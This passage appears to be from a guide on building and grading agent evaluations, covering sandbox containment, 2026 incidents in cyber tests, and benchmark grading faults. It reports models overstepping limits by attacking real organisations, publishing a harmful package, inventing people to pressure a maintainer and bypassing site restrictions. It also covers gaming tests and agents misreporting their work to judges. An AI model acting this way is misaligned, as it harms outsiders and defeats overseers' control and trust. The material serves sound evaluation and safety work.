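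Limits on money, steps and time keep a comparison fair, because a model with twice the time gets more attempts. They also restrict how much an agent can do unobserved. An agent shopping on a replica site needs only a fake payment card that works nowhere else. A time limit that is too short causes unfair failures, so testers should report how many runs reached it.

Resetting the environment cannot undo actions that reach real people, such as sending an email, publishing a file, making a purchase or submitting a form to a public office, so these actions need the strictest control. For most tests, the builder can provide a stand-in, such as a mail server that stores messages without delivering them or a language model that plays the recipient. If a test must include real actions of this kind, a person should approve each one before it takes effect.

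The Australian guidance advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse each of its tools, its permissions and its network access. It also advises them to rehearse an emergency shutdown. An operator who has never tried to stop a run may find out too late that closing the conversation leaves the agent's programs running.

### One action space for every model

These controls affect scores as well as risks. The harness experiment by Zhang and colleagues and the blocking of GitHub on SWE-Bench Pro both suggest this, although neither isolates the effect of the tool list. This evidence is still reason enough to give every model the same action space in evaluations that compare models.

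When two models are tested with different tool lists, the task can be easier for one of them even if the lists look equivalent. For example, one harness might let a hotel agent search for bookings by surname, while another requires the booking reference. The agent in the first harness can finish without asking the customer anything, but the agent in the second fails unless it asks for the reference, so the two harnesses test different abilities.

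Harnesses should also report a refusal in the same words. If one answers a forbidden call with "not permitted" and another lets it time out, an agent in the second may mistake the refusal for a fault and keep trying. In most failed ThinkingBox runs, the agent did not recover from an error or an unsuccessful lookup, so how a harness reports errors could matter a good deal.

Safety filters belong on the same list. Developers often release models with classifiers, separate programs that block certain requests and answers. Testers of hacking ability frequently have these switched off to measure what the underlying model can do. If one model runs with its filters and another without, the difference between their scores includes the effect of the filters. A monitor that ends suspicious runs can also distort the comparison, because it may wrongly interrupt one model more often than another. The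 tester should apply the same monitor to both models and report interrupted runs separately.

### July 2026: access by mistake

A missing control is riskier in a test of hacking ability, where the agent's task is to break into computers, than in a hotel test, where it mostly spoils a score. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. After this disclosure, Anthropic began searching its old cyber evaluations.

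Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the company's review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. These six runs made up three incidents and involved three organisations. Each task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to find a piece of hidden data on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments.

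Several controls were missing. Neither company had checked every path to the internet before the runs. The instructions set no limits on where the agent could look for the hidden data. Nobody was watching the runs live in a way that would have exposed the open connection. Neither company reviewed the transcripts or network logs thoroughly enough to notice it afterwards. The classifiers that Anthropic adds to its released models would have blocked what the models did, but they were off, as is usual in such tests. Irregular had also given one fictional company a name that was the address of a real website.

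In the terms of the hotel table, attacking an outside system was possible, though both companies believed it was impossible and forbidden. Nobody had told the agents that it was forbidden. Anthropic had described the action space to them incorrectly and had not described their authority.

The false description also gave the agents a reason to misread what they found. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a harmful software package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided it was in a simulation and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded its target was real.

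Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, Anthropic (2026) revised that judgement. It now thinks the models were biased towards believing in the simulation despite considerable evidence against it, and were reckless in pursuing the task. It also regrets inferring what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. The first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

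The revision rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points within the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real had no meaningful effect, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A clear statement of authority would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but Anthropic would have needed a closed network or a monitor for Mythos 5. The experiments were small and covered only a handful of unusual runs, but they are evidence against relying on instructions alone.

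### August 2026: access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident, but it had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

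In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it notes that in several cases careful people stopped the agent when no technical barrier would have.

| | Anthropic's July report | AISI's August report |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
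| What the testers told the agents | They were in a simulation without internet access | No specific instruction against misusing the internet or deceiving people |
| Live monitoring built for the test | Absent | Absent |
| How the testers found out | A search of old transcripts, up to about three months later | A general security alert, within about three days |
| Runs with actions against outsiders | 6 of 141,006 reviewed | 10 of 122 |

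We can't use the last row to estimate how much more dangerous deliberate access is. Anthropic's total covers runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and many of those may have had no connection. AISI's total covers one difficult exercise in which every agent was online. AISI also set up the task wrongly in some of those runs, which led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This fault only partly explains why agents broke out of the intended scope, because they also did so in some runs where they had what they needed.

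AISI had given agents unrestricted network access so that they could download tools. This also let them send messages, open accounts and propose changes to other people's software, none of which they needed for downloading tools. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider soon enough as models became more capable. Permissions that were safe for an earlier agent should be reviewed before a new one takes the same test.

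The open connection also undermined the reset. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI could rebuild its own machines between runs, but the messages stayed on a public website, so later runs had help that earlier ones lacked.

In October, Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action it had seen in its evaluations and internal use. Besides the link-shortening cases, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the cyber incidents. Southern (2026) reports in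 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Anthropic's practices for evaluation partners

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic had since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that it also follows internally.

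A cyber evaluation should run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without internet access by default. Its only outside connection should be to the model's interface, and the access keys should stay outside the sandbox. Testers should verify this configuration before each evaluation. A builder could run a script on every machine the agent may control to try to reach an outside server, and cancel the evaluation if any attempt succeeds. Checking the configuration file alone would not have been enough in July, when two companies understood the intended configuration differently.

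Next, the model about to be tested should look for weaknesses in the sandbox, since it may find gaps that its testers overlooked. It first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants this done under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. A failed attempt shows only that the model found no way out in the time it had, and the evaluation itself may involve thousands of runs. Partners must also confirm that each challenge can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a solution outside the challenge.

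The instructions should then name the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. Anthropic asks partners to phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to avoid claims like "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whether or not the network is open. If the network is open by mistake, the claim is false, and an agent that trusts it may conclude that the websites it can see are part of the simulation.

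The evidence for this wording is indirect. Opus 4.7's response to signs that an attack was unauthorised suggests that some models take account of whether an action is authorised, but that experiment did not compare the two phrasings. In July, Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but its later tests make that less certain. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulated task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time.

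For this reason the practices also require a monitor that follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. The tester gives the monitor the scope of the exercise. If the agent goes beyond that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. Anthropic's own monitor can block an action before the tool carries it out, which matters for actions that can't be undone.

A simple calculation helps to explain why a monitor is worth having even when violations are rare. Suppose an agent leaves its scope in a fraction q of runs, a monitor stops a fraction m of those in time, and the tester carries out n runs. The chance that at least one gets through is

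1 − (1 − q(1 − m))ⁿ

With q = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, the chance is about 63 per cent without a monitor and about 5 per cent with one that stops 95 per cent of violations. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the monitor works as well in dangerous runs as in others. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the original incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated. The same reasoning had led the agent to act, so the two safeguards failed together. Network traffic is better evidence, because a connection to an outside address is real whatever the agent has written about it.

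If this kind of monitor lowers the model's reward by ending runs during training, the model may learn to avoid detection. Anthropic's training environments therefore use a modified version designed to give the model no incentive to evade it.

### Containment and realism

Testers opened these networks partly to make the tests realistic. AISI wanted to measure what a model could do for a capable human attacker, who would have the internet and any tool found there. A test without internet access may underestimate that ability, and a government that relies on the result could be unprepared for what the released model can do. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

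But live access makes a test only partly more realistic. An agent that finds notes from earlier agents faces a situation no real attacker would, and its score partly reflects the earlier agents' work. Websites change between runs, so the tester can't give two models the same test. The people whose systems the agent can reach never agreed to take part, and a more accurate score doesn't help them if an agent attacks those systems.

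The builder of an evaluation can supply much of what an agent needs from the internet without giving it internet access. The builder can install tools beforehand, keep a local copy of a software registry and store documentation as fixed pages. Replica websites can replace the real ones, and simulated people can answer messages. These substitutes cost money and will leave out things the builder did not think of. When an agent fails because the local copy lacked a tool, the failure is unfair, and the tester has to add the tool and rerun the task.

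Domain names raise a smaller version of the same conflict. Internet standards reserve endings such as .test and .example, which can never belong to a real site, so a fictional company with such an address would have avoided the confusion in the July case. But an agent that sees such an ending can tell that the company is fictional, and may behave differently as a result. Testers who want realistic names can list the targets' exact addresses in the instructions, so that the agent doesn't have to infer from appearances which systems it may attack, and block everything else at the network.

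The organisations involved have since moved towards containment, some further than others. AISI used to grant internet access by default in cyber tests but now requires a reason, and it is building finer network controls into its simulated networks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned its evaluations, and that it can resume most of its work. Anthropic's August practices allow evaluations that need the internet, provided it first works out with the partner whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope, while its October decision for internal evaluations is stricter.

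AISI's later investigation of its incident starts from the principle that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026). That is the right standard for any action that could reach outsiders, because testers don't yet know how the model will behave. It is too strict for actions whose effects stay inside the environment, where a tester may want to see whether an agent gives an undeserved refund. Nothing is lost by testing the hotel agent offline, but a hacking test may lose something, so testers should publish its score with a note that the agent had no internet access and a list of the tools it had instead.

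## Defining success as a check on the resulting state

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed ThinkingBox runs and found that in most of them the agent appeared to have finished the task. In 80.9 per cent, the agent had called a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally. In 67.2 per cent, the last tool response was also free of errors. A grader that relied on these signs would have passed those runs, so a test of success has to examine the records themselves.

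### From a task to a test

The builder can compare the records before and after a run. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for 224 office tasks on copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Its software saves every table at the start and end of a run, then lists the records the agent added, deleted or edited.

Call this list of changes D. The task determines R, the changes it requires, and F, the harmless changes that may accompany them, such as a new "last updated" time. The run passes if

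R ⊆ D ⊆ R ∪ F

The left half fails a run when a required change is missing, and the right half fails it when the agent has changed anything else. The right half saves the builder from listing everything the agent must leave alone, which would be nearly the whole database.

Many tasks have more than one correct result. If two rooms tie for the cheapest, an agent may book either. The builder writes a separate R and F for each acceptable result, and the run passes if it fully satisfies any one pair. An agent that books both rooms fails, because under either pair the second booking is an extra change.

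The checklist paper by Zhu and colleagues gives an example from BIRD, a benchmark in which agents write database queries. One task is to find the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, a reasonable query could return all of them or only one, but the grader accepts only the result of its reference query. ThinkingBox avoids this problem by leaving out tasks with several defensible results. This simplifies grading, but it means ThinkingBox can't measure how agents handle such tasks.

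### The hotel task, tested three ways

Suppose that the booking tool in the quiet-room task offers a fixed list of room preferences. A test that is too loose checks one field:

```
pass if booking.special_requests is not empty
```

A test that is too strict prescribes both the route and every character of the result:

```
pass if tool calls = [get booking, get customer profile,
                      modify booking, update ticket]
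    and final database = expected database, character for character
```

A better test states what must change and what may vary:

```
D = all differences between the starting and final databases

required:
    booking.special_requests = {quiet room, away from elevators,
                                away from ice machines}
    ticket.status = "solved"
    ticket.resolution_action = "modification-completed"

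free to vary:
    booking.updated_at, booking.modification_history
    ticket.updated_at, ticket.description, ticket.tags

pass if every required change is in D
    and every other change in D is to a field that is free to vary
    and the final message says the preference is not guaranteed
```

The last line needs a separate check, because the message is not in the database. If the agent's message is correct in every case, the three tests give these verdicts:

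| What the agent did | Too loose | Too strict | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Stored "high floor" and left the ticket open | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Looked up the ticket first, then made the right changes | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Made the right changes and cancelled another guest's booking | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The strict test gives the wrong verdict only in the third row, but that row describes a successful agent.

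It is hard to decide how strict a check on free text should be. In a run published by Li and colleagues, the customer asked for a quiet room, the agent stored "quiet room", and ThinkingBox passed the run. Microsoft's published sample check for the same booking requires "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines", so it would have failed this agent, even though the customer never mentioned elevators or ice machines. The expected text has to match what the simulated user tells the agent.

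The same agent wrote a seven-sentence description in the ticket. No other agent would write exactly those sentences, so the comparison evidently allows for differences in wording. A fixed list of preferences avoids this problem for the booking, but it makes the task a little easier by showing the agent what the hotel can record. If the builder keeps free text, code can still check that the agent added one entry to the right booking, and only the meaning of that entry needs judgement.

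### Kinds of check and their errors

| Check | Typical false pass | Typical false fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison of the final state | The agent read a private record or sent an email that the database does not store | The agent reached a different but equally valid result |
| Assertions on single fields | The required field is right, but the agent damaged another record | The agent stored the right value in another format |
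| Software tests | The program works only on the inputs that the tests cover | The tests require a detail that the task never mentioned |
| String matching | The reply contains the right answer among several wrong ones | The reply expresses the right answer in other words |
| Comparison with a reference sequence | The agent made the expected calls, but one of them had no effect | The agent took another valid route |

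False passes and false fails don't simply cancel out. Suppose an agent really completes a share p of its tasks, and the grader passes a share a of its failures and rejects a share f of its successes. The agent's score is

S = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)a

If the error rates a and f are the same for two agents, the gap between their scores is (p₁ − p₂)(1 − a − f). With both rates at 0.1, agents that really succeed 80 and 60 per cent of the time score 74 and 58, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. But error rates often differ between agents. An agent that writes long replies is more likely to include the right string by accident, which can reverse a ranking.

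Exact comparison can go wrong even when the expected state is correct. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) audited τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Its grader resets the database and carries out a reference list of actions to work out the expected result, but doesn't restore the agent's database afterwards. τ-bench's own software records the agent's result before the reset, so its database comparison is unaffected. But Chen's harness scored each run again after the session had ended, and so compared the reference result with itself.

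Chen replayed the agents' recorded tool calls on a clean database to correct the scores. Across 4,320 runs, the success rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent. Individual agents lost 24 to 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first. A builder can prevent this fault by saving the final state as soon as the run ends and computing the expected state in a separate database.

Software tests run the agent's program on chosen inputs, so they can miss errors that appear only on other inputs. In one SWE-bench task, an agent had to fix how seaborn, a charting library, fits curves to data with missing values. The test covered only rows in which both x and y were missing. One patch passed even though it removed missing x values and missing y values separately, which pairs the wrong points when x is missing in one row and y in another. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed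 about 5 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch. According to the checklist paper, about 24 per cent of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

String matching is common in web tests. *WebChoreArena* (2025) explains that WebArena's exact match requires the reply to equal the stored answer, while its "must include" check accepts a reply that contains the answer anywhere. *Surfer 2* (2025) counts 176 tasks that use "must include" and 45 that use exact match. An agent can pass the "must include" check by listing every plausible answer, or by writing "not 63 minutes" when the answer is 63 minutes. Exact match would reject "an hour and three minutes", even though it is correct.

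Asking the agent to return a number in a separate field, with a stated unit, solves much of this. It won't help when the stored answer is wrong, as with the 71 WebArena tasks whose labels *Surfer 2* also had to correct.

### When the sequence of actions matters

The strict hotel test requires four calls in a fixed order. If the only real constraint is that the agent looks up the booking before changing it, the four calls can occur in 12 orders. The customer-profile lookup is unnecessary, and leaving it out allows three more sequences. The test accepts only one of these 15 sequences. It also fails an agent that makes the calls in the right order but repeats a lookup after a temporary error. A matching sequence doesn't prove success either, because the booking system may have rejected the update.

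Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools in complex tasks, because a model may find an unexpected but correct route.

Some tasks do include rules about the route. Besides the ban on opening other guests' bookings, a hotel may require the customer's confirmation before a refund, and the final records will look the same whether the agent asked or not. The builder can check such rules against the log of tool calls and messages without prescribing the rest of the route:

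```
fail if any call opened a booking that belongs to another customer
fail if a refund came before the customer's confirmation
```

Each condition should correspond to a rule the agent could read. Other facts about how the agent did the task, such as the number of calls it made, can help explain a failure or show that one agent costs more than another, but they shouldn't affect whether the run passes.

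The log also has to contain only what the agent did. Chen cites an audit of a public archive, which found that the grader had added reference actions to the end of 1,523 of 2,334 records of τ-bench airline runs. In 58 records, the complete reference sequence appeared although the agent had made no tool calls. A check based on those logs would have counted the grader's actions as the agent's.

### Side effects

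An agent that adds the room preference and also deletes another guest's booking has reached the goal, but it shouldn't pass. A check on the special requests field won't detect the deletion. According to the checklist paper, WebArena and OSWorld both check only the parts of the state relevant to the task, so they can miss harmful extra actions.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents reach the goal but also make unauthorised changes, using 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the conditions for reaching the goal separately from the changes the user has authorised. For example, if a user asks to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, an agent that cancels the whole series meets the goal, since that meeting is gone, but it has also cancelled the other meetings without authorisation.

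Eleven models attempted every task once. They reached the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs, and 12.8 per cent of those successful runs also contained an unauthorised change. The 12.8 per cent figure includes runs from 45 tasks in which the request was deliberately ambiguous and the agent was supposed to ask a question before changing anything. These tasks had no goal conditions, so every run counted as reaching the goal. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs contained an unauthorised change, which is the better estimate of how often an agent completes a task but also makes a change it wasn't authorised to make.

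Differences between models are a stronger reason to check for side effects. A test of the goal alone would have rated DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 almost the same, since they reached it in 87.6 and 88.1 per cent of runs. But DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent of all its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent. The rates of unauthorised changes depend on what the benchmark counts as authorised, and they don't measure harm, because commenting on a linked ticket counts the same as sending a message to the wrong company.

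Comparing the whole database catches extra changes that remain at the end of a run. Of the failed ThinkingBox runs, 43.3 per cent left an unintended record or change behind. Many of these runs had other faults too, so we can't tell from this figure how many failed for that reason alone.

Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench checks only the target state and ignores unrelated changes, but the checklist paper records that it checks both. According to Chen, the grader compares the final database with the one the reference actions would have produced, which supports the checklist paper.

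Even a comparison of the whole database misses a change that the agent makes and then reverses. If an agent cancels the wrong booking and then restores it, the final records may be correct even though the guest has received a cancellation notice. Storing every outgoing message as a record lets the grader detect the notice. *Task Success Is Not Enough* goes further by checking every successful change in the log, whether or not its effect remains in the final state.

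### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from their own experience, earlier reports of faults and a survey of existing benchmarks. The survey covered benchmarks that eight large AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025, and others that had won academic awards. They narrowed these to 17 that tested agents and assessed ten in depth: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld.

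The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. A benchmark earned one point for each item it satisfied. For tests that compare states, the grader should accept every state that a successful agent could reach and examine irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones, and the expected state should be too complex to reach by a trivial change. Besides the faults in validity, Zhu and colleagues found shortcomings in the reporting of all ten benchmarks, which for eight included not acknowledging weaknesses in their design. They then ran experiments to measure the effect of the faults.

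| Benchmark | Fault | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Some tasks require only an unchanged database | An agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of airline tasks and 6 per cent of shop tasks |
| τ-bench | A reply may contain any amount of extra text | An agent that outputs the whole database passes 40 and 9.6 per cent |
| WebArena | String checks ignore extra text, and an LLM judge accepts empty replies on some tasks | Scores are 1.4 to 5.2 per cent too high |
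| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | The share of correct programs is about 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can change the tests | An agent can score 100 per cent without solving a task |
| OSWorld | Graders look for page elements that websites have since changed | One agent's score on browser tasks is 28 points too low |

The τ-bench result comes from tasks that the agent is supposed to refuse, such as refunding a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal and an empty reply both leave the database unchanged, so the grader can't distinguish them. The agent that did nothing beat one based on GPT-4o, which completed 35 per cent of the airline tasks. The GPT-4o agent may have refused properly in the tasks it passed, so the result doesn't show that its score was 38 points too high.

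A builder can distinguish a proper refusal from inaction by requiring the refusal to leave a record. In a ThinkingBox insurance task, a customer asks for an ID card but can't prove their identity. The agent that passed opened a support ticket, recorded which checks the customer had completed and set the ticket to "pending". Li and colleagues also require every grader to reject an agent that does nothing.

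In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and each program's output is compared with that of a correct program on random inputs. Some of the functions give the same output for almost any input. For instance, softmax turns n numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the mean of its output is always 1/n. A program meant to compute that mean would pass if it ignored its input and returned 1/n. Similarly, the function max(0, x − 2) is zero for every x between 0 and 1.

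To estimate the effect of missing test cases, Zhu and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in a sample of programs and write tests for them. They checked these tests by hand and ran them on an existing collection of generated programs. The 31 points therefore apply to that collection, and another model's programs might fail the new tests more or less often.

Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, or 28 per cent. An underestimate of 28 percentage points in the agent's success rate would therefore mean that the agent could have solved all 13.

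Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents exploit known flaws in web applications. In one attack, the agent makes the database pause and infers information from the delay. The grader checked the database log for the pause command, but the command could appear there without running. Correcting this lowered measured success by 32.5 points, which matches the paper's main result, a 33-point reduction in overestimation. A second check was meant to show that the attacked application had contacted a particular server, but agents could contact the server directly. Preventing this lowered success by 10 per cent. In both cases the grader had accepted evidence that the agent could produce without a successful attack.

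The checklist's overall scores are less useful than its individual findings. On the website for *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, SWE-Lancer scores 61.3 out of 100 and SWE-bench Verified 60.3, although an agent could pass all of SWE-Lancer without solving any of its tasks. Each item counts equally within its part of the checklist, so a fault that invalidates every result lowers that part's score no more than a minor fault does. The findings describe the benchmarks as they were in 2025, and the teams behind WebArena Verified and OSWorld-Verified have since repaired many tasks.

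### Goals with no clean database value

Databases can't capture everything an agent should do. No field records whether an apology was sincere or a report was clear. But most such tasks also have parts that code can check. Suppose an agent has to summarise last month's bookings for the hotel manager and explain a fall in revenue. Code can check that the figures match the database, that the agent sent the report only to the manager, and that it changed no bookings. A person or an LLM judge then grades only the quality of the explanation, and the run passes only if every part passes.

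In ThinkingBox, the verdict on 477 of the 507 tasks depends only on the records. The other 30 add a narrow question about the final message, such as whether it reveals a hotel's confidential classification. Li and colleagues limited these questions to keep the grading consistent, and they accept that in the 477 tasks an agent can make the right changes, describe them wrongly to the customer and still pass. A builder who cares about what the agent tells the customer has to add a check on the message.

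Sometimes there is no database to check. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a system in which one language model infers the state from the agent's tool calls and another judges whether the inferred final state is correct. This avoids building a database, but the first model can infer a change that a real system would have rejected, and the second model then judges the wrong state. Where the rules are simple, as for a hotel booking, a small working database is worth building.

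Splitting the task helps least with work such as an essay or a design, because code can check the length, format and recipient but little of what matters. The score then depends mainly on the judge.

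## What an LLM judge or a screenshot can and cannot show

Writing a separate check for every task takes time, so many testers use a language model as the grader (an LLM judge), even for tasks with a definite result, such as a booking or a saved file. The judge can assess only the evidence it receives, often just the agent's messages and a few screenshots.

### Five kinds of evidence

In the quiet-room task, the tester wants to know whether the booking now includes the customer's preference. The table lists the evidence on that question from weakest to strongest.

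| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's statement | What the agent told the customer | Whether the statement is true |
| A screenshot | What one window displayed at one moment | Whether the system saved it, and everything outside the window |
| The page's underlying structure | Exact text and field values, including some that the screen cuts off | Whether the page matches the hotel's database |
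| The transcript | What the agent did, in what order, and what its tools returned | Whether each effect lasted until the end of the run |
| The stored records, read separately | What the system holds after the run | What the agent said or read, and anything it did and then undid |

The underlying structure is the tree of elements a browser uses to draw a page. Judges usually get a simplified version, the accessibility tree, which browsers produce for screen readers. The accessibility tree gives exact values where a screenshot may be blurred, but it still describes the browser's copy of the page.

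The best source of evidence depends on the question. Only the transcript can show that the agent opened another guest's booking, and a screenshot is better than a database for judging whether a chart is legible.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar ranking into rules. It uses a language model to inspect the machine after the agent has stopped. The software around the model labels each piece of evidence as a claim or an observation, and as stored or temporary. An agent's closing message is a claim, and so is a screenshot taken before the action it is supposed to prove. VeriCUA counts a requirement as met only if it has observed the result in stored data, such as a file or a database. It needs two separate observations to count a requirement as unmet, and it can abstain if the evidence is inconclusive.

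Testers who can't query the database directly can use intermediate checks. *Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) describes software that checks an office agent's work after each save. The software can look at the screen that follows the save, reopen the record, read it through a separate read-only session or, where the application allows it, query the database. It then reports the weakest check used in the run, so readers know what "verified" means for that run.

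Abrich also shows why a better judge can't make up for missing evidence. Suppose many runs end on exactly the same screen, but in a share w of them the record is wrong. A judge that sees only the screen can't tell these runs from the others. If it passes a share v of all the runs, it also passes a share v of the wrong ones, so false passes make up

v × w

of the total. As long as some of the records are wrong, the judge can avoid false passes only by passing none of these runs.

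### When the screen shows success and the records do not

Programs often display a change before saving it. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a spreadsheet agent that typed the correct formula but closed the window before saving the file. Another agent edited an image without exporting it to the required file, and a third added a browser bookmark that did not persist. All three runs looked correct in every screenshot but failed the check on the stored result.

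A stale page can mislead a judge in the same way. Suppose the hotel agent has the booking open in two browser tabs. It adds the quiet-room preference in one tab and saves, then corrects a phone number in the other tab, which still holds the older copy. If the second save writes the whole booking, it erases the preference, but the first tab still shows it.

The screen may also show the wrong account. If two guests share a name, the agent can add the preference to the wrong guest's booking. A screenshot would then show the expected name and preference, but not the booking reference further up the page that reveals the mistake.

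Some effects never appear on the final screen. In one run on an Android phone, the user had asked for one video and the agent recorded three. A judge that looked at the final screenshot passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store. *OpenComputer* (2026) gives similar examples from spreadsheets, where success can depend on a hidden formula, and from command-line work, where the evidence is in log files.

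A judge can also misread what is visible. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) reports a task in which the user wanted Chrome to warn about unsafe websites. The agent opened the right group of settings but chose the wrong level of protection, and the judge gave it full marks. In another case, the judge failed a run because it took the playback controls visible over a video as proof that the video was not in full-screen mode. The judge could have queried the size of the window but did not, so giving a judge access to the machine's state doesn't guarantee that the judge will use that access.

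Sun, Yu and colleagues measured how often three graders make such mistakes on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software tasks (ScienceBoard). The first used only the task and the final screenshot. The second was a script that a language model wrote for each task, with full access to the machine. The third was VeriCUA. The table gives each grader's false-pass rate, the percentage of failed runs that it passed.

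| Tasks | Final-screenshot judge | Generated script | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4 | 16.9 | 7.7 |
| OSWorld | 27.9 | 25.9 | 13.9 |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.4 |

The scripts could read every record but did little better than the screenshot judge, partly because the model wrote them without first inspecting the application, and some looked for data in the wrong place. VeriCUA's rates are lower partly because it abstained on 18 to 30 per cent of runs, and the comparison counts abstentions as failures.

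Comparing VeriCUA with and without access to records is a fairer test of what that access adds. On the phone tasks, it recognised 57.6 per cent of successful runs from the screen alone and 87.9 per cent when it could also read files and databases. It made three false passes in each condition. The records mainly helped it confirm successes on which it would otherwise have abstained.

All these rates are measured against the benchmarks' own graders, which are sometimes wrong. About 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false passes on OSWorld were runs that the official grader had wrongly failed.

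### How judges err

LLM judges pass failed runs much more often than they reject successful ones. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs from the web, phones, Windows and Linux. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements. The judges saw the agent's reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots. Their false passes outnumbered their false fails by three to one, and two thirds of all their errors came from accepting an incomplete task.

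The judges' verdicts depended more on the agent's text than on the screenshots. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7 per cent of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges saw changed 5 to 7 per cent. Running the same judge twice on the same evidence, with some randomness in its answers, changed 6 to 9 per cent, so the choice of screenshots had no more effect than chance variation.

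Withholding only the agent's reasoning is a better remedy than removing all the text, which also records what the agent clicked and typed. Accuracy fell by only 1.8 points when the researchers removed the reasoning alone, compared with 7.2 points when they removed all the text.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) gives examples of judges accepting an agent's account. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a shop page. It opened the second product in the first row but described it as the right one, and the judge repeated that description as fact. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

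Long runs give a judge more chances to miss a single wrong step. In one phone run from the VeriCUA paper, the agent chose a park, but a map had shown a closer one 18 steps before the end. Two of three judges passed the run.

Asking a judge to approve every step creates a different problem. Abrich calculates that if a judge wrongly rejects each correct step with probability e, the chance that it rejects at least one of T correct steps is

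1 − (1 − e)ᵀ

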